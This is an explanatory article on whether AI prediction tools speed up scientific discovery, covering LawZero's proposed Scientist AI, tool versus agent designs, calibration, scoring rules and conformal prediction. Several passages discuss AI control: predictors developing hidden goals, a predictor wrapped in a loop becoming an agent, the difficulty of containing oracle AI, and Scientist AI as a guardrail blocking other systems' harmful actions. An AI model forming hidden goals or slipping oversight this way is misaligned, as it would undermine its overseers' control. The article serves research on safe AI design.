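# Trustworthy AI prediction tools for scientific research: whether they speed up discovery and what would make them reliable

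## What does it mean for prediction to speed up research?

A scientific prediction tool is a computer program that estimates the result of a measurement, experiment or calculation before anyone carries it out. Chemists use such programs to predict which molecules will bind to a protein, and materials scientists use them to predict which crystals will be stable. Many current tools use machine learning, which finds patterns in past results instead of following rules that a scientist wrote.

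Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build a much more general tool. He and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit whose research he directs, are developing Scientist AI, which would give probabilities as answers to questions from any field and would have no goals of its own. They expect it to speed up discovery. Most leading AI companies focus on agents, which choose actions to bring about the outcomes they are directed towards. A predictor only answers questions with probabilities or estimates. Whether that is enough to speed up research depends partly on where in the research the predictions are used.

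### The research cycle

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes science as a cycle. Researchers start with data and form several theories that could explain it. They then design and run an experiment to distinguish between the theories, and add the new observations to the data for the next round.

A prediction can replace a step in this cycle. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, lets a biologist use a computed structure instead of measuring one. More modestly, a prediction can rank the candidates for a step that people still carry out, so that researchers start with the compounds most likely to work. It can also change what researchers choose to measure. If two theories of a disease both imply that a drug will lower blood pressure, a trial that measures blood pressure cannot distinguish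 between them. A predictor that computes what each theory implies could identify a measurement for which the expected results differ.

The harm from a mistake differs across these three uses. When a tool only ranks candidates for testing, a false positive wastes one test, which reveals the error. When a prediction replaces the measurement, nobody checks it, and any error carries over into whatever the researcher builds on it. Bad guidance about which question to pursue can waste a whole project. So an error rate that is acceptable for ranking might be unacceptable for replacing measurements.

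Several kinds of system could supply the predictions. Specialised predictors, such as AlphaFold, learn from many cases where the answer is known and estimate one quantity. Their developers can score them fairly easily, but they are no use for anything else. Language models are far broader. A researcher can describe a planned study in ordinary words and ask the model what the study will find. However, these models learn from human text, and Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting what somebody would write is different from predicting what is true.

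The third kind, Scientist AI, is still a proposal, though work on it is under way. It would have a language model's breadth, but its developers would train it to estimate how probable a statement is given the evidence, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives examples of questions for it, such as whether a spacecraft will reach orbit or whether a drug will treat a particular lung disease.

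### Screening 10,000 candidates

Ranking is the easiest of the three uses to quantify. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 would work. If it tests them at random, it needs an average of 100 tests for each success. Now suppose it has a tool that flags 90% of the compounds that would work and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The tool flags 90 good compounds and 495 bad ones, so testing all 585 takes an average of 6.5 tests per success. At one test a day, the average wait for a success falls from more than three months to about a week.

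The 5% false-alarm rate applies to compounds similar to those the tool learned from. Suppose the rate rises to 20% when the laboratory moves on to an unfamiliar chemical family, again with 100 good compounds in 10,000. The tool still flags 90 good compounds, but it also flags 1,980 bad ones, so the laboratory needs 23 tests per success.

| | Compounds tested | Successes found | Tests per success | Compounds sorted correctly |
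|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1% false alarms | 189 | 90 | 2.1 | 98.9% |
| 5% false alarms | 585 | 90 | 6.5 | 95.0% |
| 20% false alarms | 2,070 | 90 | 23 | 80.1% |
| Tool that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The last row shows that accuracy can be misleading. A tool that rejects every compound sorts 99% of them correctly, more than any other tool in the table, but it finds none of the compounds researchers are looking for.

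The arithmetic behind the table is short. Write $h$ for the share of good compounds that the tool flags and $f$ for the share of bad ones. There are 99 bad compounds for every good one, so the number of tests per success is

$$1 + 99 \times \frac{f}{h}.$$

Because successes are rare, most of the candidates tested are false alarms. Raising $h$ from 90% to 100% only reduces the number of tests per success from 6.5 to just under 6. Halving $f$ from 5% to 2.5% instead reduces it to 3.75.

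An average false-alarm rate can easily hide poor performance on unfamiliar compounds. Suppose the developers tested their tool on a benchmark where nine compounds in ten were familiar and one was not. The average false-alarm rate would be 6.5%, which implies about 8 tests per success. A laboratory working only on the unfamiliar family would need 23, nearly three times what the benchmark led it to expect, and people looking for something new often want unfamiliar compounds. The tool would still help, since 23 tests per success is far fewer than the 100 needed without it. But a laboratory that planned 585 tests and expected 90 successes would get about 25. It would discover the shortfall quickly, because after 50 tests it would have around two successes instead of the expected seven or eight.

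It would not find out about the good compounds that the tool rejected. In the original example, 10 of the 9,415 rejected compounds are good, and finding each one would take more than 900 tests. If the best compound is one of those 10, the tool's rejection makes it unlikely to be found.

In a real example from materials science, *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) compared machine-learning models as pre-filters in searches for stable inorganic crystals. Of the first 10,000 crystals that the best models predicted to be stable, up to six times as many were stable as in a random selection of the same size. This gain isn't comparable with the fifteenfold saving in the imaginary laboratory, because the largest possible gain depends on how rare successes are. A perfect filter gives a hundredfold gain when one candidate in 100 works, but only a sixfold gain when one in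 six does.

Riebesell and colleagues also found that a model can estimate energies accurately and still produce many false positives. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is at or below a threshold set by competing materials, so even a small error can misclassify a candidate close to that threshold. A model with a low average error can therefore still lead researchers to spend money testing many unstable crystals.

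### Three claims that travel together

Advocates of predictive AI for science tend to make three claims at once: that prediction saves research time, that developers can make the predictions trustworthy, and that none of this requires an agent with goals. LawZero makes all three about Scientist AI in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true while another is false.

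The screening example shows that a fairly unreliable tool can still save a lot of time. A tool can also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, without saving a single test. This happens if it gives each of the 10,000 compounds the same 1% chance.

A predictor can have no goals of its own and still give untrustworthy answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, 2026) uses "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and says that an honest predictor can be mistaken if it has too little data or starts from bad assumptions. The paper's formal safety argument covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but not harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. A predictor could therefore satisfy everything in that argument and still lead a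 laboratory to test the wrong compounds.

The claim that research needs no agent is the hardest of the three to pin down, partly because Bengio and colleagues state it at two strengths. In their summary, they write of "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery" (reinforcement learning is training by reward), but in the detailed discussion they write that agentic AI "may not be needed". Their argument better supports the weaker wording. They describe a procedure in which the system proposes informative experiments and people carry them out or simulate them, but they don't compare it with using an agent. They also suggest that narrow systems might be sufficient "for now", since most investigations stay within one domain. Even if all of this is right, it shows that research can proceed without agents, and a laboratory choosing its tools will also want to know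 which approach is faster.

### What separates a predictor from an agent

Bengio's group breaks agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and the group holds that removing any one of them would avoid most of the danger of losing control. The group plans to make Scientist AI intelligent while restricting its affordances and, as far as possible, eliminating its goals.

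Goal-directedness is the hardest of these properties to define. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier trained in the standard way, to give high probability to what the data contain, has no such preference, but it gains one if its developers make one class count double.

This standard is stricter than it looks. A drug company may well think that missing a good compound is worse than testing a bad one, and may want to train its screening tool accordingly. By the group's definition, that would build a small preference into the tool. The company can avoid this by having the tool report plain probabilities and deciding for itself how high a probability has to be before it pays for a test. The preference then belongs to the people using the tool, and anyone can see it and change it.

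Specialised predictors mostly count as safe under these definitions, since they have narrow knowledge and can only return a number. Language models are harder to classify. According to the group, a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text has no goals, but developers usually add some afterwards, through instruction tuning or by rewarding answers that people like. A scientist who asks such a model for a probability is using it as a predictor, but that doesn't make the model non-agentic, meaning designed without goals.

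Whether a system is only a predictor also depends on the software around it and on who or what acts on its answers. Somebody could ask a pure predictor which action would best achieve an aim, carry out the answer automatically, feed the result back in and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this loop turns their own system into an agent. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that a system is only a predictor by inspecting the trained network alone.

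### Tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI

People in AI safety were arguing about this distinction well before language models could do much. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

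Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by the instructions they follow after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person. If the tool would do better with more data, it can explain what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to its users. Bengio's group now proposes a similar division of labour for experiments.

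He thought "tool mode" should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software at the time could run that way. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves separate steps of scoring actions and executing them, so a programmer could leave out the execution. The prediction about defaults has held up poorly, since by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were presenting the non-agentic system as an alternative to the leading companies' direction. The guess about separable steps is still disputed, and some critics argue that useful tools tend to become agents.

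A related idea is the Oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper considers the motives such a system might have, reviews various methods of controlling it, and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. Karnofsky objected that discussions of oracles assumed an agent shut in a box, with aims that its makers had to contain, whereas his tool would have no aims.

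Scientist AI borrows from both. Its designers acknowledge that a machine that only answers questions is an old idea, and they accept the old worry that its answers still affect the world through the people who read them. They add a plan for using training to produce a system without goals. Karnofsky could more or less assume that a route planner has no goals, but nobody can safely assume that of a large network that has learned from human writing. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose to "train the AI within the box", so that preferences are unlikely to form.

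The 2025 proposal lists three uses for Scientist AI. It would help human scientists make progress faster, in healthcare among other fields. It would act as a guardrail, estimating whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm, so that dangerous actions could be blocked. It would also help researchers work out whether, and how, anyone could build superintelligent AI safely. The guardrail is the short-term part of the plan because the group thinks it can build a first version by adapting existing language models. The full system, trained from scratch, is the long-term part.

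## What makes a prediction trustworthy, and how is that measured?

A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability was right. If a tool gives a compound a 70% chance of binding to a protein and the compound doesn't bind, the estimate may still have been right, because three in ten compounds with that chance should fail to bind. Statisticians therefore judge a tool on many predictions with known outcomes. Weather forecasters developed many of the methods for doing this, since they make predictions every day and soon see the outcomes.

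### Calibration and sharpness

If a tool is calibrated, about 70% of the compounds to which it gives a 70% chance of binding do bind. A tool is sharp if its probabilities are far from the base rate (the overall frequency of successes), towards 0 or 1. Checking calibration requires outcomes, but sharpness depends only on the predictions, so a tool that gives 0% or 100% at random is as sharp as possible and also worthless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

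Suppose that 20 out of 100 compounds are active, meaning that they have the effect a laboratory wants. Tool A gives every compound a 20% chance. Tool B gives 70% to 20 compounds, of which 14 are active, and 7.5% to the other 80, of which 6 are active. Both tools are perfectly calibrated. But Tool A doesn't help the laboratory choose which compounds to test, so it needs an average of five tests per success. With Tool B, it can test the 20 likely compounds first, and among those it needs about 1.4 tests per success.

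Calibration checks can miss this kind of difference. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of weather forecasting with four imaginary forecasters. The best one knew the current state of the atmosphere and gave the right range of outcomes for it. Another gave the same long-run range every time, which made its 90% intervals about 40% wider than they needed to be. A third chose at random between forecasts that were too high, too low or too vague. The check recorded the percentile of the forecast range at which each outcome fell. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all four forecasters' percentiles essentially did.

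### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The most common rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. For the two tools above, the calculation is

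$$\text{Tool A:}\quad \frac{20 \times 0.8^2 + 80 \times 0.2^2}{100} = 0.16$$

$$\text{Tool B:}\quad \frac{14 \times 0.3^2 + 6 \times 0.7^2 + 6 \times 0.925^2 + 74 \times 0.075^2}{100} = 0.0975.$$

The reason for squaring the gap is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that a compound has probability $q$ of being active, but reports $p$. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

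She can't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen her expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule with this property strictly proper.

Scoring rules that look sensible can fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$ instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed in a 20% chance would get the best expected score by reporting 0%. Accuracy has a similar problem because it only counts whether the outcome the tool rated more likely happened, so a tool gains nothing by reporting 20% instead of 0%.

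The choice of scoring rule matters even though a program has no private beliefs to misreport, because developers train programs by adjusting them until they score well. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper rules are preferable even when no human forecaster is involved. Counting errors on active compounds double in training, which Bengio and colleagues object to on safety grounds, also distorts the predicted probabilities. For a compound with a 20% chance of being active, the program would score best by predicting 33%.

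The log score is another strictly proper rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to what happened, averaged over cases. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a tool gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. If the tool gave it 0.1%, the Brier penalty is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log penalty is 6.9. At 0%, the log penalty is infinite. This severity could be an advantage when successes are rare and valuable, since the difference between 1% and 0.1% might decide whether anyone tests a compound.

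### Splitting the score into parts

Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three terms. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, a tool gives the probability $P_k$ to $n_k$ cases, $o_k$ of which turn out to be successes, and the overall success rate is $\bar{o}$. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

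Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the tool separates likely cases from unlikely ones. If the tool is calibrated, resolution also measures sharpness. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no tool can change it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), by Bröcker, extends this decomposition to all proper scores.

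Tool C sorts the compounds exactly as Tool B does but is overconfident. It gives 95% where Tool B gives 70%, and 1% where Tool B gives 7.5%.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Tool B | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.0975 | 0.34 |
| Tool C | 0.0159 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.1134 | 0.47 |

Tool C is badly calibrated but still beats Tool A on both scores, though only narrowly on the log score. A laboratory that has seen the outcomes can easily turn Tool C into Tool B by replacing every 95% with 70% and every 1% with 7.5%. Siegert shows that the reliability term is exactly the improvement in the Brier score from this kind of relabelling. Relabelling can't turn Tool A into Tool B, because Tool A's predictions don't contain the necessary information. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to correct than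 missing information, as long as the laboratory has outcomes for similar cases.

Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score means little by itself. The useless tool from the screening example, which gives all 10,000 compounds the same 1% chance, scores 0.0099, far better than Tool B's 0.0975. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only when they come from exactly the same set of cases.

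Even on the same cases, a tool's measured improvement depends on what it is compared with. Siegert looked at forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities by averaging the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The forecasts scored 0.138 (lower is better), against 0.22 for the long-run distribution of temperatures, an improvement of more than a third. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer scored 0.18. The forecasts improved on that by less than a quarter. Developers of a screening tool should likewise compare it with whatever simple rule chemists would use otherwise, as well as with the base rate.

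### Problems with binned calibration error

Most tools give a slightly different probability to almost every case, so testers check calibration by sorting the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that succeeded. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Machine-learning researchers often report it as their main evidence that a model's probabilities are trustworthy.

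Tool A has an expected calibration error of zero, which is one reason not to rely on that measure alone. Another is that errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the tool gives half the compounds in a bin a 62% chance of being active, and 68% of them are. It gives the other half a 68% chance, and 62% of them are. The average prediction and the share of active compounds are both 65%, so the bin shows no error, even though the tool has ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

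The result also depends on the number of bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The reliability term was zero with a single bin and grew as they used more bins. With few bins, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score, because they leave out variation within each bin.

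Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance alone can make a well-calibrated tool look poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives each of 20 compounds a 70% chance of success, the observed success rate will miss 70% by about eight percentage points on average. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* reports that the standard method overestimates the score's reliability term because of the same bias, and proves that no method of splitting the score removes it completely. It therefore makes sense to compare tools by a proper score first and then use the bins to find out what went wrong.

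### Conformal prediction

Scientists often want a range instead of a probability. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a range with a guarantee to the output of any predictor. Suppose a chemist has a tool that predicts melting points, and 99 compounds that the tool never saw in training. In the most widely used version of the method, she would:

1. Predict the melting point of each of the 99 compounds, measure it, and record the size of the error.
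2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and, for a 90% target, take the 90th. Say it is 12°C.
3. Add and subtract 12°C for every new prediction. If the tool predicts 150°C, she reports a range of 138°C to 162°C.

The guarantee follows from how the new compound's error ranks against the other 99. If the new compound is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 12°C. In general, with $n$ held-out cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the chemist takes the error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

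This argument doesn't depend on how the tool works or how its errors are distributed. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that it holds even for an arbitrarily bad model. Conformal prediction can still produce valid ranges for a bad model, but they will be too wide to be useful because the model's errors are large.

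The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 compounds (the 99 and the new one) is equally likely. That assumption fails if the chemist picks the new compound because it is unusual. It can also fail if she follows up only the compounds with the best predictions, since overly optimistic predictions are more likely to make the list. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 compounds. For her own set, the coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value) will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

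### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Suppose 90% of a laboratory's compounds are familiar and 10% are novel. If the predicted ranges contain the true value for 95% of the familiar compounds but only 45% of the novel ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The ranges meet a 90% coverage guarantee even though they miss the true value for 55% of the novel compounds.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor's predicted ranges for how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients and still be wrong for everyone under 25. Each patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to people like them. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had already proved that no useful method can offer this for every individual case without assumptions about the data. When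 the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. This is because, without assumptions, any case might be an exception to the pattern in similar cases, and measuring those cases can't rule that out.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. But 99% ranges can be far wider than 90% ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better without further assumptions.

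A laboratory can do better if it names the groups in advance. It can then calculate a separate error limit for each chemical family from held-out compounds in that family. But it needs at least nine measured compounds from a family to get a finite 90% range, and many more to get a stable one. Those measurements don't exist yet for a family that nobody has studied. Other researchers have tried adding assumptions instead. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several of these attempts, including one that assumes the errors follow a particular kind of distribution.

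### When the new cases differ from the old ones

If a laboratory knows how its new cases differ from the held-out ones, it can correct for the difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this by weighting the held-out errors. If one type of compound makes up 10% of the held-out cases but 40% of the new work, each held-out error of that type gets a weight of 4, and each of the others gets a weight of 2/3. The laboratory then finds the error limit as before.

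They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases when the new data resembled the old. When they deliberately made the test cases different, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting the errors brought it back to 90.8%, but the results varied more from one split to the next because a few heavily weighted cases had most of the influence. In the example with the 40% type, 100 held-out compounds would be only about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, by the standard rule of thumb.

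Tibshirani and colleagues knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. A laboratory would have to estimate them, which takes many new cases but not their outcomes. The method also requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), this is true in many scientific settings, but a laboratory would have to check that it is true in its own. The hardest condition to meet in discovery is that every type of new case must have had some chance of appearing among the old ones. If a chemical family had no chance of being in the held-out set, the method has no errors from that family to count more heavily, so it cannot help with predictions for that family.

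Gibbs and Candès dropped these conditions in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method takes a stream of cases and, as the outcomes arrive, widens the ranges after misses and narrows them after successes. It handles large, sudden and unknown shifts, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker, because coverage holds only on average over the whole stream. The misses could all come just after the laboratory moves to a new family. Because the method adjusts only when outcomes arrive, it suits a laboratory that gets results every day better than one that waits two years for a trial.

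### Noise and ignorance

A tool might give a compound a 50% chance of testing positive for either of two reasons. The compound may be near the test's detection limit, so that repeated tests come out positive half the time. This uncertainty comes from noise, and more training data won't remove it. Or the compound may give the same result every time but belong to a family missing from the tool's training data, in which case a single measurement might remove the uncertainty. A laboratory needs to know which kind of uncertainty it has when deciding what to measure next.

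An ensemble is a common way to find out. Developers train several models on the same problem, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and compare their answers. If five models all give 50%, the likely explanation is noise. If they give 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the data leave the question open. For a yes-or-no outcome the total variance is $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability, and it splits exactly:

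$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p \text{ between models}}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The total is 0.25 for both sets of answers. In the set where all five models agree, all of it is noise. In the other set, 0.105 is noise and 0.145 is disagreement between the models.

Combining models can produce useful probabilities. The Pacific sea temperature forecasts combined seven separate climate models and had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 from always giving the base rate. However, disagreement between models is only an indirect sign of how uncertain a prediction is. Models trained on the same data in similar ways can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and this seems most likely for cases unlike anything in the data.

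### Declining to answer

A tool can also abstain, returning no prediction when its uncertainty is too high. In the example with 95% coverage on familiar compounds and 45% on novel ones, a tool that abstained on every novel compound would have 95% coverage on the rest. If it abstained on only half of the novel compounds, coverage would be about 92% across all the remaining compounds but still 45% on the remaining novel ones.

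Tools that can decline to answer are harder to compare, because a tool can improve its score by answering only easy questions. Testers therefore need to report the share of cases answered alongside the score, or compare tools on the cases that all of them answered. Declining also makes a tool less useful to researchers, since the cases it declines are often the new ones they care about most. But a refusal is still useful if it leads them to run the experiment instead of trusting a guess.

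The chemist can easily set how often a warning goes off for familiar compounds. She can rank the 99 held-out compounds by how unusual the tool rates them, and flag any new compound it rates as more unusual than at least 95 of them. About 5% of familiar compounds will then trigger a false alarm. She can only find out how many unfamiliar compounds the warning catches by testing it on some.

### What to require of a tool

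A tool can pass any one of the following tests and fail the others, so a laboratory needs evidence on each.

- The tool should be calibrated on the kind of case the laboratory will use it for. This takes a fair number of outcomes: about 80 compounds given 70%, for example, to check that figure to within ten percentage points.
- It should be sharp enough to change what the laboratory does, and should beat both the base rate and the simple rule that researchers would otherwise use, on the same cases.
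- It should give a warning when a case is unfamiliar. Developers can test this by leaving whole families of compounds out of the training data and counting how many of them the tool flags.
- It should pass a prospective test, in which the developers record its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. This prevents them from choosing the most flattering version afterwards, and stops the answers from leaking into the training data. The test should include some compounds that the tool ranked low, because otherwise nobody will find out what it missed.

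## How is the proposed Scientist AI meant to produce honest probabilities?

A laboratory can test a screening tool on compounds whose results it already knows. Scientist AI would also have to answer unsettled questions, such as what causes a disease, some of which may never be resolved. Its designers have therefore tried to define the right answer in advance as the posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad initial estimate (the prior) and updating it on all the available evidence.

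In the system described in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, software would first rewrite raw text so that every claim has a source. A neural network, the predictor, would learn from the rewritten text to estimate posterior probabilities. Another learned component, the explainer, would suggest intermediate statements that might help answer a question. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, would then release the answer, or withhold it if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

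### Separating what people said from what is true

A language model that trains on the sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely to produce that sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the internet were flooded with such claims, each extra copy would make the model worse. Their solution is the rewriting step, contextualization, which turns a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website into a record that the site made it in 2025. That record is true whether or not the Earth is flat, and further copies only give the predictor more information about the people who make the claim.

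Every record in the rewritten dataset is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act gives what somebody said, who said it, where and when. Most text would become communication acts, including greetings and expressions of taste, which are neither true nor false by themselves.

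The predictor then treats the truth of a claim as an unknown to estimate. A scientist can ask for the probability that a drug works, and not just whether an expert would say so, by wording the question the way the dataset words facts.

It isn't always obvious whether a piece of text should be recorded as a fact or as someone's claim. If the software records a patient's blood pressure from a journal article as a fact, a fabricated reading becomes a fact too. If it records the reading as a claim made in the article, the predictor can allow for fraud and error but has fewer facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but don't provide a finished algorithm, so this choice is still open. They would let the system's designers treat some scientific statements as facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. That statement is a conclusion from many measurements,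 so somebody has to judge when a conclusion is secure enough to count as a fact.

### Ten press releases

Attributed claims can still be evidence about the world. How strong they are depends on how much more likely people are to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. Press releases are usually positive, so say a release would praise the drug with probability 95% if it works and 80% if it doesn't. One positive release then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.80 or about 1.19, which raises the probability that the drug works from 10% to about 12%.

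Suppose there are ten positive releases. If nine of them copied the first, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 12%. If all ten came from independent sources, the likelihood ratio is 1.19 to the tenth power, which is about 5.6, and the probability rises to 38%. By comparison, a single trial that detects a working drug 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 16. One positive result from it would raise the original 10% to 64%.

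The predictor might lack the information to determine whether the releases were independent. If it started with a 50% chance that they all copied one source, its answer would be about 16%, much closer to 12% than to 38%, because the agreement is evidence of copying. Ten independent releases would all be positive only about 16% of the time, whereas ten copies would always agree. Contextualization helps because it keeps the dates and sources the predictor needs to estimate whether the releases were copied.

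### Weighing competing theories

Most scientific questions involve theories as well as single claims. Bengio and colleagues want a prior that favours theories with shorter descriptions, so that each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. A theory's posterior probability is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory.

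Take two theories, and suppose for simplicity that they are the only candidates. Theory 2 is 10 bits longer than theory 1, so its prior odds are 1 to 1,024. But it fits the data 4,096 times better. The posterior odds are 4,096 to 1,024, or 4 to 1, which gives theory 2 a probability of 80%. If theory 1 gives some future event a 10% chance and theory 2 gives it 70%, the prediction is the weighted average:

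$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 58\%.$$

If twelve observations were each twice as probable under theory 2 as under theory 1, theory 2 would fit them 4,096 times better. The prediction changes as these observations come in.

| Observations | Probability of theory 2 | Predicted chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 12 | 80% | 58% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 70% |

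After eight observations, theory 2 fits the data 256 times better, so a method that chose the best-fitting theory would predict 70%. The posterior prediction, which averages over the theories, is only 22%, because a longer theory has more ways to fit the data by luck. This averaging is the main way the design is supposed to avoid overconfidence.

The result depends on the language used to write the theories, because the language determines their length. If theory 2 were 13 bits longer rather than 10, the prediction after twelve observations would be 30% instead of 58%. After twenty observations, the difference would be less than one percentage point. An honest posterior can therefore be quite arbitrary when data are scarce, as they often are at the edge of a field.

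### Training towards a posterior that nobody can calculate

The real calculation involves far more than two theories and is too large to do exactly. Even 100 yes-or-no statements have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations of truth values. The predictor is therefore a neural network that learns to approximate the result and can answer each question quickly.

Its developers don't have the correct posteriors to train it on, but they can penalize inconsistent answers. Suppose the predictor gives the drug a 10% chance of working and uses the 95% and 80% figures for the press release, but then gives the drug a 40% chance after one release. Bayes' rule requires 12%. Training can reduce this inconsistency even though nobody knows whether the drug works. A set of false beliefs can also be consistent, so the training must also make the predictor fit the recorded data. Bengio and colleagues require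 a training objective whose only optimum is the posterior, but they don't commit to a particular formula.

The explainer helps with questions that are too hard to answer in one step. If the question is whether a cancer drug will succeed in a trial, the explainer might suggest the statement "the drug reaches the tumour". Suppose the predictor gives this statement a 60% chance of being true, and gives the trial a 50% chance of success if it is true and 5% if it isn't. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. The explainer can suggest several sets of statements, and the system averages the results. The system can also show the statements to the user, who can disagree with a particular step.

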